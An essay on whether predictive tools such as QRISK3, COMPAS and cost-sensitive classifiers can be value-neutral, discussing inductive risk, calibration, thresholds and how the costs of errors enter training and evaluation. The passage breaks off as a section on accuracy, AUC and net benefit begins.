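# Value judgements in the design of predictive tools, and why their intended use must be stated

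## What does it mean to call a predictive tool value-neutral?

A predictive tool is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate something not yet known about them. Banks use such tools to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict who will be arrested again, and hospitals to predict which tumours are malignant. Some are short equations, while many newer ones come from machine learning, in which a computer searches large datasets for patterns. In both cases, people decide what the tool predicts, which records it uses, and how high the estimate must be before anyone acts on it.

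Do those decisions require value judgements, meaning judgements about what is good, bad or more important, rather than about what is the case? Philosophers of science have long argued over the same question about science in general. The public is also divided. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that Johnson cites in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, 40% of respondents thought that decisions by algorithm could be free of human bias, while 58% thought that programs would always reflect it. It is hard to say who is right without a definite meaning for "free of values", which is easier to work out using a real tool as an example.

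### From patient records to a prescription

QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease, mainly heart disease and stroke, within ten years. Doctors in England use it when deciding whether to offer a patient a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle built it from the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017). None of these patients had a recorded diagnosis of the disease or a statin prescription at the start of follow-up.

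The target is the outcome that developers train a tool to predict. For QRISK3, it is a first entry for coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or mini-stroke in a patient's GP, hospital or death records. During the study, 363,565 patients had such an entry. Angina that no doctor recorded does not count. Statisticians call a recorded outcome like this a proxy, because it stands in for the outcome of real interest.

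Each patient supplies one training example, which pairs facts recorded at the start, such as age, smoking, blood pressure, ethnic origin and the deprivation of the area, with what happened later. Training searches for the weights on those facts that best reproduce what happened. A formula called the loss function defines "best" by setting how heavily each error counts. A common one squares the gap between the score and the outcome, with 1 for disease and 0 for none. A patient with a score of 0.1 then adds 0.81 to the total if they fall ill and 0.01 if they stay well. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Classification*, a textbook chapter, that over a whole population the score with the smallest squared loss is the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded facts. The QRISK3 team fitted separate equations for women and men using a different method, Cox regression,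 which can account for patients who move away before the ten years are up.

The tool gives each person a score, such as a ten-year risk of 12%. The developers tested the scores for two properties on 2.67 million patients from other practices. One was calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed ones. For example, about 10% of the people with a score of 10% should go on to have the outcome. The developers sorted patients into tenths by predicted risk, compared the predicted with the observed risk in each tenth, and found good agreement.

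The other property was discrimination, which the AUC measures. The AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. QRISK3 reached 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men on a version of this measure that allows for incomplete follow-up. A high AUC does not make scores calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, imagine dividing every score from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would now score too low to be offered the surgery she needs. The AUC also does not account for the harm that errors do, so Van Calster and colleagues deny that any AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

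A predictive tool can flag people for action only after somebody sets a threshold score. For QRISK3, the threshold is set by NICE, the institute that writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England. Its guideline tells doctors to offer 20 mg of atorvastatin, a statin, to people who score 10% or more, and not to refuse it to someone below 10% who has an informed preference for it. The 10% threshold is not part of QRISK3's equations. *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators*, a comparison of such tools in people with schizophrenia, traces it to health-economics modelling.

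A tool that flags people can make two kinds of error. It can flag someone who does not have the outcome, which is a false positive, or fail to flag someone who does, which is a false negative. Suppose that 1,000 people all score exactly 10% on a perfectly calibrated tool. If the threshold is 10%, the tool flags all of them. About 100 will fall ill and about 900 will be false positives, even though there is nothing wrong with the scores. Raising the threshold to 11% eliminates the false positives, but the 100 or so people who fall ill become false negatives. Which threshold is better depends on how many false positives are as bad as one false negative, which cannot be determined from the patients' records.

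### Four claims under one name

Calling QRISK3 "value-laden" could mean several things. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, treats any such statement about an algorithm as a statement about its designers' choices. This avoids the claim that an artefact can itself contain values, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls more controversial. Sterkenburg then uses a taxonomy from the philosopher Zina Ward's *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021), in which values can cause a choice, be affected by it, motivate it or justify it.

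QRISK3 exists because of people's values. They want fewer heart attacks and strokes, and the team added new risk factors partly because NICE had warned in a guideline that the previous version might underestimate some patients' risk. The tool also affects things that people value. A patient who scores 10% instead of 9% is offered a statin, which may prevent a stroke and may, less often, cause muscle pain. About 16% of people on high-intensity statins report such pain, and NICE attributes roughly one in twelve of those cases to the drug.

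Sterkenburg follows Ward in finding both of these claims true and trivial. Every machine-learning project starts with someone deciding that a problem is worth the effort, and every tool in real use has real effects, so the claims don't distinguish one tool from another. A statistician who regards QRISK3 as a model of neutrality can accept both and still hold that view. The claims are trivial only at that level of generality, though. Knowing that research has consequences doesn't show which values a specific choice promotes, and these can be surprising, as Ratti and Russo stress in *Science and Values*. For example, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that the habit of comparing models where data and computing power are plentiful favours the centralisation of power and works against privacy.

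The third claim is about motives. Ward's example is a politician who votes for better healthcare benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company. The vote may still be justified by the needs of old people. The QRISK3 paper provides a more ordinary example. Many records lacked a blood pressure or cholesterol reading, so the team filled the gaps with five sets of estimates, a number they say they chose partly because of the capacity of their servers. That motive is practical, but motives belong to particular people, and another team might have chosen five for purely statistical reasons. Finding that a choice had a certain kind of motive therefore does not show that it needed one of that kind.

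The dispute is over the fourth claim, that some design choices cannot be adequately justified without values. The 10% threshold is an example, because no fact about arteries makes 10% correct and 8% or 15% incorrect. Anyone who defends it, however good their motives, has to weigh the strokes it prevents against the years of tablets, the side effects and the cost to the health service. Johnson similarly asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure and self-interest, could build a value-free algorithm.

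One reply is that if the evidence leaves two options equally good, the engineer could toss a coin, and no values need come in. Ward, in a later chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, shows that the success of this reply depends on which of the four claims it is aimed at. The coin does remove values as a motive for the choice, but the effects on patients are the same however the choice was made. Ward thinks the reply works for justification, "but only by giving up on justification altogether". That seems right, and because a coin toss gives no reason for setting the line at 10%, it is a poor defence for anyone who must answer to the patients the tool flags.

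### What the value-free ideal allows

Defenders of neutrality accept that science involves some values. They distinguish epistemic values, which concern finding the truth, from non-epistemic values, which concern anything else, such as safety, equality or profit. The usual list of epistemic values comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and consists of accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness.

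Builders of predictive tools have to assume something about the world, perhaps that risk rises smoothly with age, because data alone never determine a prediction. Indefinitely many rules agree about every patient in the records but disagree about the next one. Mathematicians have made this point precise in the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that any learning method will do badly on some possible population.

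According to the value-free ideal, the judgements internal to science should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values", in the philosopher Heather Douglas's formulation, which Elliott quotes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*. This is a claim about how scientists ought to reason, so examples of scientists whose politics influenced their judgements do not refute it. The ideal applies only to the assessment of results. Johnson notes that everyone in the debate agrees that values may decide which problems researchers take up.

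In its strongest form, the ideal for predictive tools is that values may determine which question is asked and what action is taken, but should not affect the inference between the two. On this view, a health service may decide that strokes matter enough to predict, and NICE may decide that a 10% risk justifies offering a statin, but values should not affect whether a particular smoker of sixty is judged to have a risk of 12% or 17%. Sterkenburg describes a way of drawing the boundary that further supports the ideal. The loss function, and even a requirement of fairness between groups, can count as part of stating the problem. Evidence and accuracy then seem to be the right guides for finding the rule that solves it. Sterkenburg adopts this division as a simplification and doubts that the two parts stay separate in the design of real systems.

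Critics dispute the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Johnson gives the example of a sleeping drug that was approved after trials that ignored metabolic differences between men and women, so women took too high a dose. Treating the male body as the standard case was simpler, and simplicity is on Kuhn's list, but this simplification also reflected an old social ranking. The example gives good reason to doubt that simplicity is purely epistemic, but less reason to doubt that accuracy is, since an obvious complaint about the trials is that they got the dose wrong for women. Sterkenburg finds the general argument hasty for a related reason. A developer can adopt an assumption because it is probably true of the patients in question, and that is an epistemic reason whatever the social setting. He still concludes that non-epistemic reasons are unavoidable in practice, because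 convenience, computing limits and the supply of data also shape every real design.

In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus against the ideal of value-neutrality among philosophers who work on science and values, although new defences keep appearing. The most important defence for predictive tools is that a modeller can report the probability and leave every decision to someone else.

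### Value-laden, biased and mistaken

None of this makes "value-laden" a term of abuse. The 10% threshold is value-laden, and a committee can defend it in public with reasons that many patients would share. Bias in the everyday sense is a different matter, and QRISK3 may contain an instance. NICE's committee noticed that the patients whom the developers grouped under "severe mental illness" included many with depression, which the committee thought raises cardiovascular risk less than schizophrenia or bipolar disorder does. Scores for people with those two conditions may therefore come out too low. If they do, the scores are wrong by anybody's values, and better data would correct them. No amount of data would correct the 10%, because it is not an estimate of anything. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of "inductive bias", but they mean only the assumptions that a method needs in order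 to generalise at all.)

A tool can also be objectionable when its predictions are accurate. A drug seller could build a tool that predicts, with excellent calibration, which patients are desperate enough to pay double. The objection would be entirely to what the seller does with the scores.

Both sides agree that values enter the design of a predictive tool somewhere, so asking whether the tool is value-neutral in general is not very informative. It is more useful to ask which design choices cannot be justified without value judgements, and the answer depends on how the tool will be used. QRISK3's grouping of mental illnesses may matter little when estimating how many statins a region will need next year, but in a clinic for people with schizophrenia it could determine who is offered treatment.

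## Can a modeller stay neutral by reporting only probabilities?

QRISK3's developers did not have to decide who should get a statin, because NICE set the 10% threshold. If that threshold is the only value judgement, other modellers could also stay neutral by reporting probabilities and leaving every decision to the people who use them. Philosophers of science have debated this proposal since the 1950s. It began as a reply to what they now call the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a conclusion that the evidence supports but does not guarantee.

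### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in 1953. Brown sets out a four-step version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis about the world. It only makes the hypothesis more or less probable.
3. Scientists must therefore decide how probable a hypothesis has to be before they accept it.
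4. That decision depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.

Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements in their role as scientists. Adapting one of his illustrations, Johnson says that engineers who test buckles for car seat belts should demand more certainty than those who test them for trouser belts, because a faulty seat belt can kill someone. Similarly, software that detects human shapes with 75% accuracy would be tolerable for switching on the lights in an office, but a self-driving car that uses it to avoid pedestrians needs near-perfect accuracy.

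Heather Douglas rebuilt the argument in 2000 on the idea of moral responsibility. Brown reproduces a formal reconstruction that he wrote with Jacob Stegenga. In a shortened form, it goes like this:

1. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
2. Anyone with those responsibilities ought to consider the predictable consequences of their errors, at work as well as at home.
3. Scientists therefore ought to consider the predictable consequences of errors in their research.
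4. If those consequences include harm to health, livelihoods or anything else besides knowledge, weighing them requires non-epistemic values, which then have a legitimate role inside scientific reasoning.
5. Some research has consequences of this kind.
6. In that research, non-epistemic values therefore have a legitimate role inside scientific reasoning.

Douglas's main example was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists have to choose how strong a statistical result must be before they report an effect. A lenient standard produces more false positives, which could lead to needless regulation of industry, while a strict one produces more false negatives, which could lead to deaths. Douglas did not allow values to count as evidence. A toxicologist who dislikes the chemical industry has no extra reason to believe that dioxin is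 harmful, but may accept weaker evidence of harm because the consequences of missing it are so serious.

Douglas also extended the argument to choices that come before the final verdict, such as which data, methods and interpretations to accept. This matters for predictive tools because a modeller who never announces a verdict still makes those choices.

### The doctor and the veterinarian

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 by denying that scientists need to accept or reject hypotheses at all. As Karaca (2021) recounts in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Jeffrey imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a child polio vaccine from a batch that might contain active virus, and a veterinarian deciding whether to give the same vaccine to a monkey. A scientist's single verdict on whether the batch is safe will suit at most one of them, because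 a mistake would have different consequences for each.

Reporting a probability avoids the conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the laboratory reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of active virus. The doctor thinks infecting a child would be 5,000 times as bad as leaving the child unvaccinated, so the expected harm of injecting is about five times that of waiting. The veterinarian thinks infecting the monkey would be only 100 times as bad as leaving it unvaccinated, so the expected harm of injecting is about a tenth of that of waiting. The doctor therefore refuses the batch and the veterinarian uses it, and both decisions are sensible given the same report.

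Jeffrey accepts that decisions need value judgements but leaves those judgements to the people who act. Philosophers usually read his reply as a defence of value-free science, although Sterkenburg points out that Jeffrey himself saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists should only supply probabilities.

The reply seems to fit many predictive tools. Johnson applies it to COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The maker's guide describes case management in five steps and puts the score in the first, assessment. Practitioners then interpret the results, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate it. One judge might use the score to decide on bail, and another to decide who should get help to stay out of trouble. A mistaken "high risk" would do much more damage in the bail hearing, so it makes sense for each judge to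 weigh the errors for the decision at hand.

### What a probability already rests on

Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%. This second hypothesis could also be wrong, with consequences for anyone who relies on it. The scientist could attach a probability to it too, but the same problem would arise each time, without end.

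Defenders of Jeffrey have two answers. The first is that having a degree of confidence in a hypothesis does not mean accepting it, so there is no risk of accepting it wrongly. Critics object that human scientists are too far from ideal reasoners for this to describe them, but Johnson allows that software might come closer. The second answer is that the regress is harmless in practice. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, follow the philosopher Tobias Henschen in arguing that researchers can tightly limit random error in a well-run study and then stop. They can catch systematic errors in other ways, such as through control groups and replication.

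The second answer is stronger for predictive tools than for most of science, because anyone can compare predicted risks with what later happens, as QRISK3's developers did. But two well-calibrated tools can still give the same patient different risks. A tool that gave every patient the average risk of the population would be perfectly calibrated. So would a tool that took smoking into account and got the frequencies right for smokers and non-smokers, but it would give a smoker a different percentage. Brown similarly argues that, in science generally, several defensible methods of estimating a probability can give different answers.

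Douglas and Daniel Steel raise a different difficulty, about the judgements made before anyone calculates a probability. Steel wrote in 2015, in a passage that Karaca quotes, that assigning probabilities depends on "accepting data, background knowledge, and probability models", any of which could be wrong. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, illustrates the problem with a study by Pierson and colleagues of racial bias in police stops in the United States. The archives recorded each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers thought that this could introduce errors, and that asking drivers, or having a third party look at their licence photographs, might reduce them. If the officers' records hide a real bias, a model built on them will wrongly show no bias, and needed reforms may never happen. Whoever accepts the records as good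 enough takes that risk, even if everyone agrees on the question the study should answer.

Some defenders of value-freedom think the modeller could include such doubts in the final probability, since the laws of probability can be used to combine uncertainties. Brown replies that inductive risk consists of an uncertainty and a possible harm, and that the harm may differ from one step of the research to the next, so combining the uncertainties does not combine the harms. The modeller could instead publish the results for every option and let users pick, which works well for one or two disputed choices. But ten independent choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions of the model, more than any doctor or judge could compare. Drawing on earlier work with Joyce Havstad, Brown argues that scientists can leave some of these decisions to others but never all of them.

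The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2012 that value judgements affect even a climate modeller's estimates of uncertainty. Climate models combine well-established physics with many approximations, and a modeller with two ways of solving a problem may know that each makes a different kind of error more likely. Winsberg concluded that choosing between them reflects a value judgement. Karaca reports two objections. Wendy Parker thought that Winsberg exaggerated the influence of social values on uncertainty estimates. Margaret Morrison accepted that estimating uncertainty has subjective elements but denied that this makes it any less epistemic.

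These objections limit what Winsberg can claim. A modeller who picks an approximation because colleagues use it, or because it runs quickly, is not relying on a view about whose losses matter more. Parker calls such a choice "epistemically unforced", meaning that no purely epistemic reason decisively favours one option. But an unforced choice can still change a person's score, and if that person asks why, habit justifies the choice about as well as a coin toss would. Parker and Morrison give good reasons to doubt that social values drive most modelling choices, but they do not show that modellers can justify every choice without appealing to those values.

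### Tools that report a decision

Jeffrey's reply assumes that the user receives a probability. Many tools give only a verdict, and Karaca argues that their developers cannot avoid judging how bad each error is.

Karaca's main example is a textbook model for deciding on loans. It multiplies facts about an applicant, such as income and savings, by weights, adds up the results, and accepts the applicant if the total exceeds a cut-off. Training on past customers' records sets both the weights and the cut-off. The model outputs only "accept" or "reject", so a loan officer has no probability to consider. A bank eager to lend will think it worse to reject a reliable customer, while a cautious bank will think it worse to accept an unreliable one. If developers build these different priorities into the training, the same records produce a model with different weights.

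Treating both errors as equally bad does not avoid the problem. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 patients have cancer. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99% of the time but finds no cancer. Karaca uses this kind of case to show why overall accuracy can be misleading when the outcome is rare. Because they value patients' safety, developers of a cancer tool usually count a missed case as much worse than a false alarm, which leads to extra checks.

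A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the bank should have asked for probabilities instead. Karaca acknowledges that classification models can also produce probabilities, and the bank could apply its own costs to those after training. So the argument applies to tools that output verdicts, and largely does not apply to QRISK3. Anyone who hopes that algorithms in general can be neutral still has to concede a lot, because most machine-learning programs, as Johnson observes, go on to classify people or things, since organisations adopt them to automate decisions.

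A tool that outputs a number between 0 and 1 may not be reporting a probability. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 10 of them later fall ill. The tool must give them all the same score, s. If the loss function squares the gap between score and outcome, the total loss is 10(1 − s)² + 90s², which is smallest when s is 0.1, the true frequency. If the loss is the gap itself, the total is 10(1 − s) + 90s, or 10 + 80s, which is smallest when s is 0. If developers keep the squared loss but count each patient who falls ill nine times, because they consider a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, the total is 90(1 − s)² + 90s², which is smallest when s is 0.5.

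| How training counts errors | Best score for the 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Squared gap | 0.1 |
| Plain gap | 0 |
| Squared gap, with each ill patient counted nine times | 0.5 |

All of these scores could appear on a doctor's screen as percentages, but only 0.1 is the patients' risk. A doctor who takes 0.5 to mean a 50% chance of illness, and then leans towards treatment because missing an illness is so harmful, has counted that harm twice. Anyone who wants to follow Jeffrey's advice must either choose a loss function that recovers true frequencies or correct the scores afterwards. They must also tell users that the result is a probability.

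Karaca agrees with Jeffrey that part of testing a model is purely epistemic. Once developers have chosen the test data and the measure of performance, they can find out how well the model fits those data just by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes. But Karaca thinks that whether the fit is good enough for the intended use can be settled only by appeal to the users' values. QRISK3's calibration test belongs to the epistemic part, because two people who disagreed about health policy could run it and get the same result.

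### Are learning algorithms value-laden in principle?

Johnson's more general argument would apply even to a tool that reports good probabilities. It starts from underdetermination, the idea that records alone never determine a prediction, so designers must add assumptions. Defenders of the value-free ideal would let Kuhn's epistemic values guide the choice of assumptions, and Johnson asks what justifies preferring those values to others.

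The question comes from the philosopher Helen Longino, who set a list of feminist values beside Kuhn's. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones in other fields. Longino pointed out that accepted theories have often made gender invisible, which can be a good reason to value novelty. She also favoured theories that recognise many kinds of things over the simple ones Kuhn preferred. Designers of algorithms face a similar choice between a simple model with a fixed form and a flexible one that can follow differences between groups. Johnson expects that anyone defending their choice will eventually have to mention what the tool is for and the social setting where people will use it. Simply insisting that epistemic values come first would assume the point in dispute. If this is right, even an ideal designer could not keep social values out of the design.

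Sterkenburg, who finds this argument hasty, divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject at hand, and gives epistemic reasons for both. One common rule is to choose, from a fixed class of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that, with enough training cases, this rule will very probably choose a model whose error rate on new cases is close to the lowest in the class. The proof assumes that the class is restricted enough and that the training cases are a random sample from the same source as future cases. This result is a reason to use the rule whatever one's politics. The theorists who proved the result were also not working in the kind of particular social setting on which Longino's argument relies.

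Sterkenburg illustrates the assumptions with a program that LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail. The team designed the network on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. They had good reason to think this true of handwriting, and restricting the network in this way made it more likely to read new digits correctly. Sterkenburg accepts that, if Hume was right about induction, nobody can give such assumptions an ultimate justification. But social values could not provide one either, so the lack of one does not show that the assumptions must rest on social values.

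Sterkenburg does think non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in practice, because of compromises like those in the same program. The usual training method adjusts a model in small steps, following the slope of the loss function. A simple count of errors has no useful slope, so the team used squared error. They also had to choose starting weights and other settings that had no uniquely best option. Even the theorem's assumption of random sampling is popular partly because it makes the mathematics easier. Sterkenburg adds that social and ethical considerations plausibly enter too, because choices about the problem, the loss function and the learning method affect one another.

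Sterkenburg seems right about the general argument, since QRISK3's developers could defend an assumption about age with evidence about ageing. But his concession may matter more to the people who receive the scores. Nobody would complain if a shortcut made a digit reader slightly worse at recognising sevens, but if a shortcut in a health model gives less accurate scores to patients with an unusual pattern of risk, those patients can reasonably ask whether the time saved was worth it, which is a question about values. Sterkenburg also leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument of principle against value-freedom.

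### A recent defence of value-freedom

Uygun Tunç and Tunç challenge the argument from inductive risk. Unlike Jeffrey, they grant for the sake of argument that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. They deny that scientists need social values to decide how much evidence is enough.

Their main example is statistical significance. Researchers in many fields use a 5% threshold, so when there is no real effect, they wrongly report one about 5% of the time. Critics say the evidence gives no reason to choose 5% over 1% or 10%. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that fields have epistemic reasons for their thresholds. Particle physicists use a much stricter threshold than psychologists because the two fields differ in typical sample sizes and in the share of tested hypotheses likely to be true. Within psychology or economics, researchers with opposing politics use the same 5%, which would be odd if social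 values determined it. A shared threshold also lets scientists compare and combine studies.

They admit that the exact cut-off is fuzzy, like the number of grains that makes a heap, but they think values would not make it sharper. Suppose researchers testing whether a drug causes breast cancer relax the threshold from 5% to 9% because they are especially worried about missing a harm to women. The researchers still cannot explain why 8.99% should count as evidence and 9.01% should not, and they will raise more false alarms.

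There must be a limit on how far values can move a threshold. Simmons and colleagues showed in 2011 that, with loose enough standards, researchers could find statistical support for the claim that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that if the limit is epistemic, science is value-free after all, and if there is no limit, people can use their values to produce whatever evidence they want. But an epistemic limit could rule out absurdly loose standards and still leave a range within which the threshold depends on values.

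Finally, they distinguish drawing a conclusion from acting on it. A government may restrict a chemical on weak evidence without any scientist having to believe it is harmful. They consider the reconstruction of Douglas's argument valid but unsound, because it treats publishing a finding, which is a form of speech, as conduct. In the latest version of the paper, *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), they present value-freedom as an ideal for controlling errors across the scientific community over the long run.

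Brown's 2024 article predates theirs but addresses earlier defences that rely on similar moves. Brown objects that separating belief from action has little to do with how science works, because scientists make public assertions, and asserting is an action. Policymakers also often need advice too soon to wait for the long run. Scientists can protect themselves by hedging, but a heavily hedged claim may be too vague to help anyone. How much to hedge depends on whether silence or error would do more harm, so Brown thinks hedging brings back the value judgement it was supposed to avoid.

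The disagreement is about whether the pursuit of truth alone can determine a threshold. Uygun Tunç and Tunç believe that each field has a best balance between making discoveries and avoiding mistakes, and that researchers can approximate it using only scientific aims. Brown cites Torsten Wilholt, who replied to an older defence that pursuing truth involves both believing what is true and avoiding what is false, and does not settle how to trade one against the other. Brown and Wilholt have the better case, because researchers can use sample sizes and the share of true hypotheses to work out how many errors of each kind a threshold will produce, but not to decide how many missed discoveries are as bad as one false one. Still, a common standard has advantages, especially for findings that many people will use for purposes nobody can foresee.

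The two sides are closer on predictive tools than on science in general. When a score of 10% leads to an offer of statins, the threshold triggers an action, so Uygun Tunç and Tunç's own distinction implies that NICE should take social values into account when setting it. Brown would agree, and would add that developers had to weigh some harms before the tool could produce any score.

### What developers can leave to users

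Jeffrey's division of labour works for the threshold if people agree on the target and the scores are calibrated. A doctor and an insurer could use the same 12% estimate and weigh the errors differently, without the developers knowing or sharing their priorities. But the developers will still have chosen which outcome to predict, which records to trust and which loss function to use, and a user can't undo those choices by moving the threshold.

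The user also needs to know what the number means. A QRISK3 score is the chance of a first recorded diagnosis within ten years and does not show how severe the illness would be or how much a statin would reduce the risk. A doctor who mistakes it for the chance of dying, or for a lifetime risk, will weigh the wrong harms even if the score is well calibrated.

Users may also defer to a score instead of weighing it. Johnson cites studies in which the results of risk-assessment programs influenced judges' rulings, often increasing sentencing disparities for people from marginalised groups. A developer who can foresee this has some responsibility for how the score is presented. If the screen shows a doctor "high risk" instead of 12%, somebody has already chosen a threshold, and the doctor may not know who chose it or why.

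## How do the costs of errors enter a tool?

If a tool's scores are calibrated, anyone who knows the threshold can calculate how its users must weigh false positives against false negatives to justify that threshold. The calculation starts from a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each combination of decision and outcome. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money.

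| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | C_FP |
| Not flagged | C_FN | 0 |

Correct decisions are assigned a cost of zero because each error's cost is the extra harm compared with the correct decision for the same person. C_FP is how much worse it is to flag someone without the outcome than to leave them alone, and C_FN is how much worse it is to miss someone with the outcome than to flag them. Correct decisions can still cause harm, since an ill person who gets the right treatment may suffer side effects.

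Suppose a person's risk is p. Flagging them is a mistake only if they do not have the outcome, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of not flagging them is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both doesn't change it. If one miss is as bad as nine false positives, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

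The formula also shows what a threshold implies about the costs of errors. Anyone who flags people above a threshold t is treating one miss as being as bad as (1 − t)/t false positives, whether or not anyone said so. That ratio is nine at a threshold of 10% and 49 at a threshold of 2%.

This reasoning depends on calibration. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women due for surgery. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more. But 23% more tumours were malignant than ADNEX had predicted. At a cost ratio of nine, the threshold with the lowest total cost was 6%.

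### Three versions of one tool

A hypothetical tool gives 1,000 people calibrated scores. One hundred people have a risk of 40%, 300 have a risk of 10% and 600 have a risk of 2%. On average, 40, 30 and 12 people in these groups will have the outcome, for a total of 82. The table shows what happens under three views of how bad a miss is.

| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | Flagged | True positives | False positives | Missed | Accuracy |
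|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false positive | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 91.8% |
| 4 false positives | 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 42 | 89.8% |
| 19 false positives | 5% | 400 | 70 | 330 | 12 | 65.8% |

The most accurate version finds nobody, like the model in Karaca's cancer example. Somebody who thinks a miss is as bad as 19 false positives would also judge it the most harmful of the three. Its 82 misses are as bad as 82 × 19 = 1,558 false positives. Flagging 100 people produces 60 false positives and 42 misses, which are as bad as 60 + 42 × 19 = 858 false positives. Flagging 400 produces 330 false positives and 12 misses, which are as bad as 330 + 12 × 19 = 558. By that judgement, the version that flags 400 is the least accurate but does little more than a third of the harm of the most accurate one.

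The scores are the same in every row, so no one could work out which row to choose by building a better model of the same kind of risk. The choice between the last two rows determines what happens to the 300 people with a 10% risk, 30 of whom will have the outcome.

### Training, threshold and choice of model

Setting the threshold is the most visible way to build the costs of errors into a tool, but developers can also do it through the loss function used in training or the measure used to choose between finished models.

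Cost-sensitive training counts some errors more heavily than others. Counting each ill patient nine times, as in the earlier example of a loss function, turns a 10% risk into a score of 50%, which suits a program that flags everyone above 50%. Elkan's general rule for such programs is to multiply the weight of each training example without the outcome by t/(1 − t) to get the effect of a threshold t. For a threshold of 5%, the weight is 1/19. Among the 300 people with a 10% risk, the 270 without the outcome then count as about 14, against 30 with it, so their score becomes 68% and the program flags them. The score of the 2% group rises only to 28%, so the program flags the same 400 people as before.

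Both approaches can lead to the same decisions, so Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. He also argues that reweighting has little effect on what some standard learning methods produce.

The advice has an important exception for models too simple to represent the true risks. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, moving the threshold is sufficient when a model is flexible enough to represent those risks and there is enough data. A model that is too simple will fit some people badly, and the best compromise depends on the cost ratio, so the costs belong in the training.

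Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give an example from breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose estimated risk is high enough, but the recommended threshold has varied from 1.66% to 3%. By the formula, one miss counts as much as about 59 false positives at the lower threshold and 32 at the higher. The team trained one model in the usual way and another to make its decisions at 2%. Over all possible thresholds, the second model did clearly worse, with a log loss (a standard measure of error in probabilities) of 0.193 against 0.155. Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest error of the four models compared, at 0.0123 against 0.0153 for each of the others. A team that looked only at the overall log loss would have discarded the model that did best in the range doctors use.

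Developers can also change the cost ratio without meaning to. When an outcome is rare, many of them "balance" the training data by duplicating people with the outcome or deleting people without it. In the 1,000-person example, balancing 82 people against 918 amounts to counting each person with the outcome about 11 times. A program that flags everyone above 50% would then behave as if the threshold were 8.2% and flag 400 people. The outcome's rarity would have set the cost ratio, even though rarity does not make a disease worse to miss. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, advise against balancing because the data no longer represent the patients. Elkan's reweighting is easier to defend because it requires someone to state the costs first.

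Maximising the Youden index, a popular way of choosing thresholds, has the same problem. The index is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, plus the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag, minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the best threshold by this measure is always the frequency of the outcome. They want thresholds to be chosen for medical reasons instead. When they asked clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, the thresholds that seemed reasonable ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, one miss counts as much as 19 false positives, and at 40%, it counts as much as 1.5.

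### What accuracy, AUC and net benefit assume about costs

A team that trains several models and keeps the one that scores best on some measure adopts whatever cost ratio is built into that measure.

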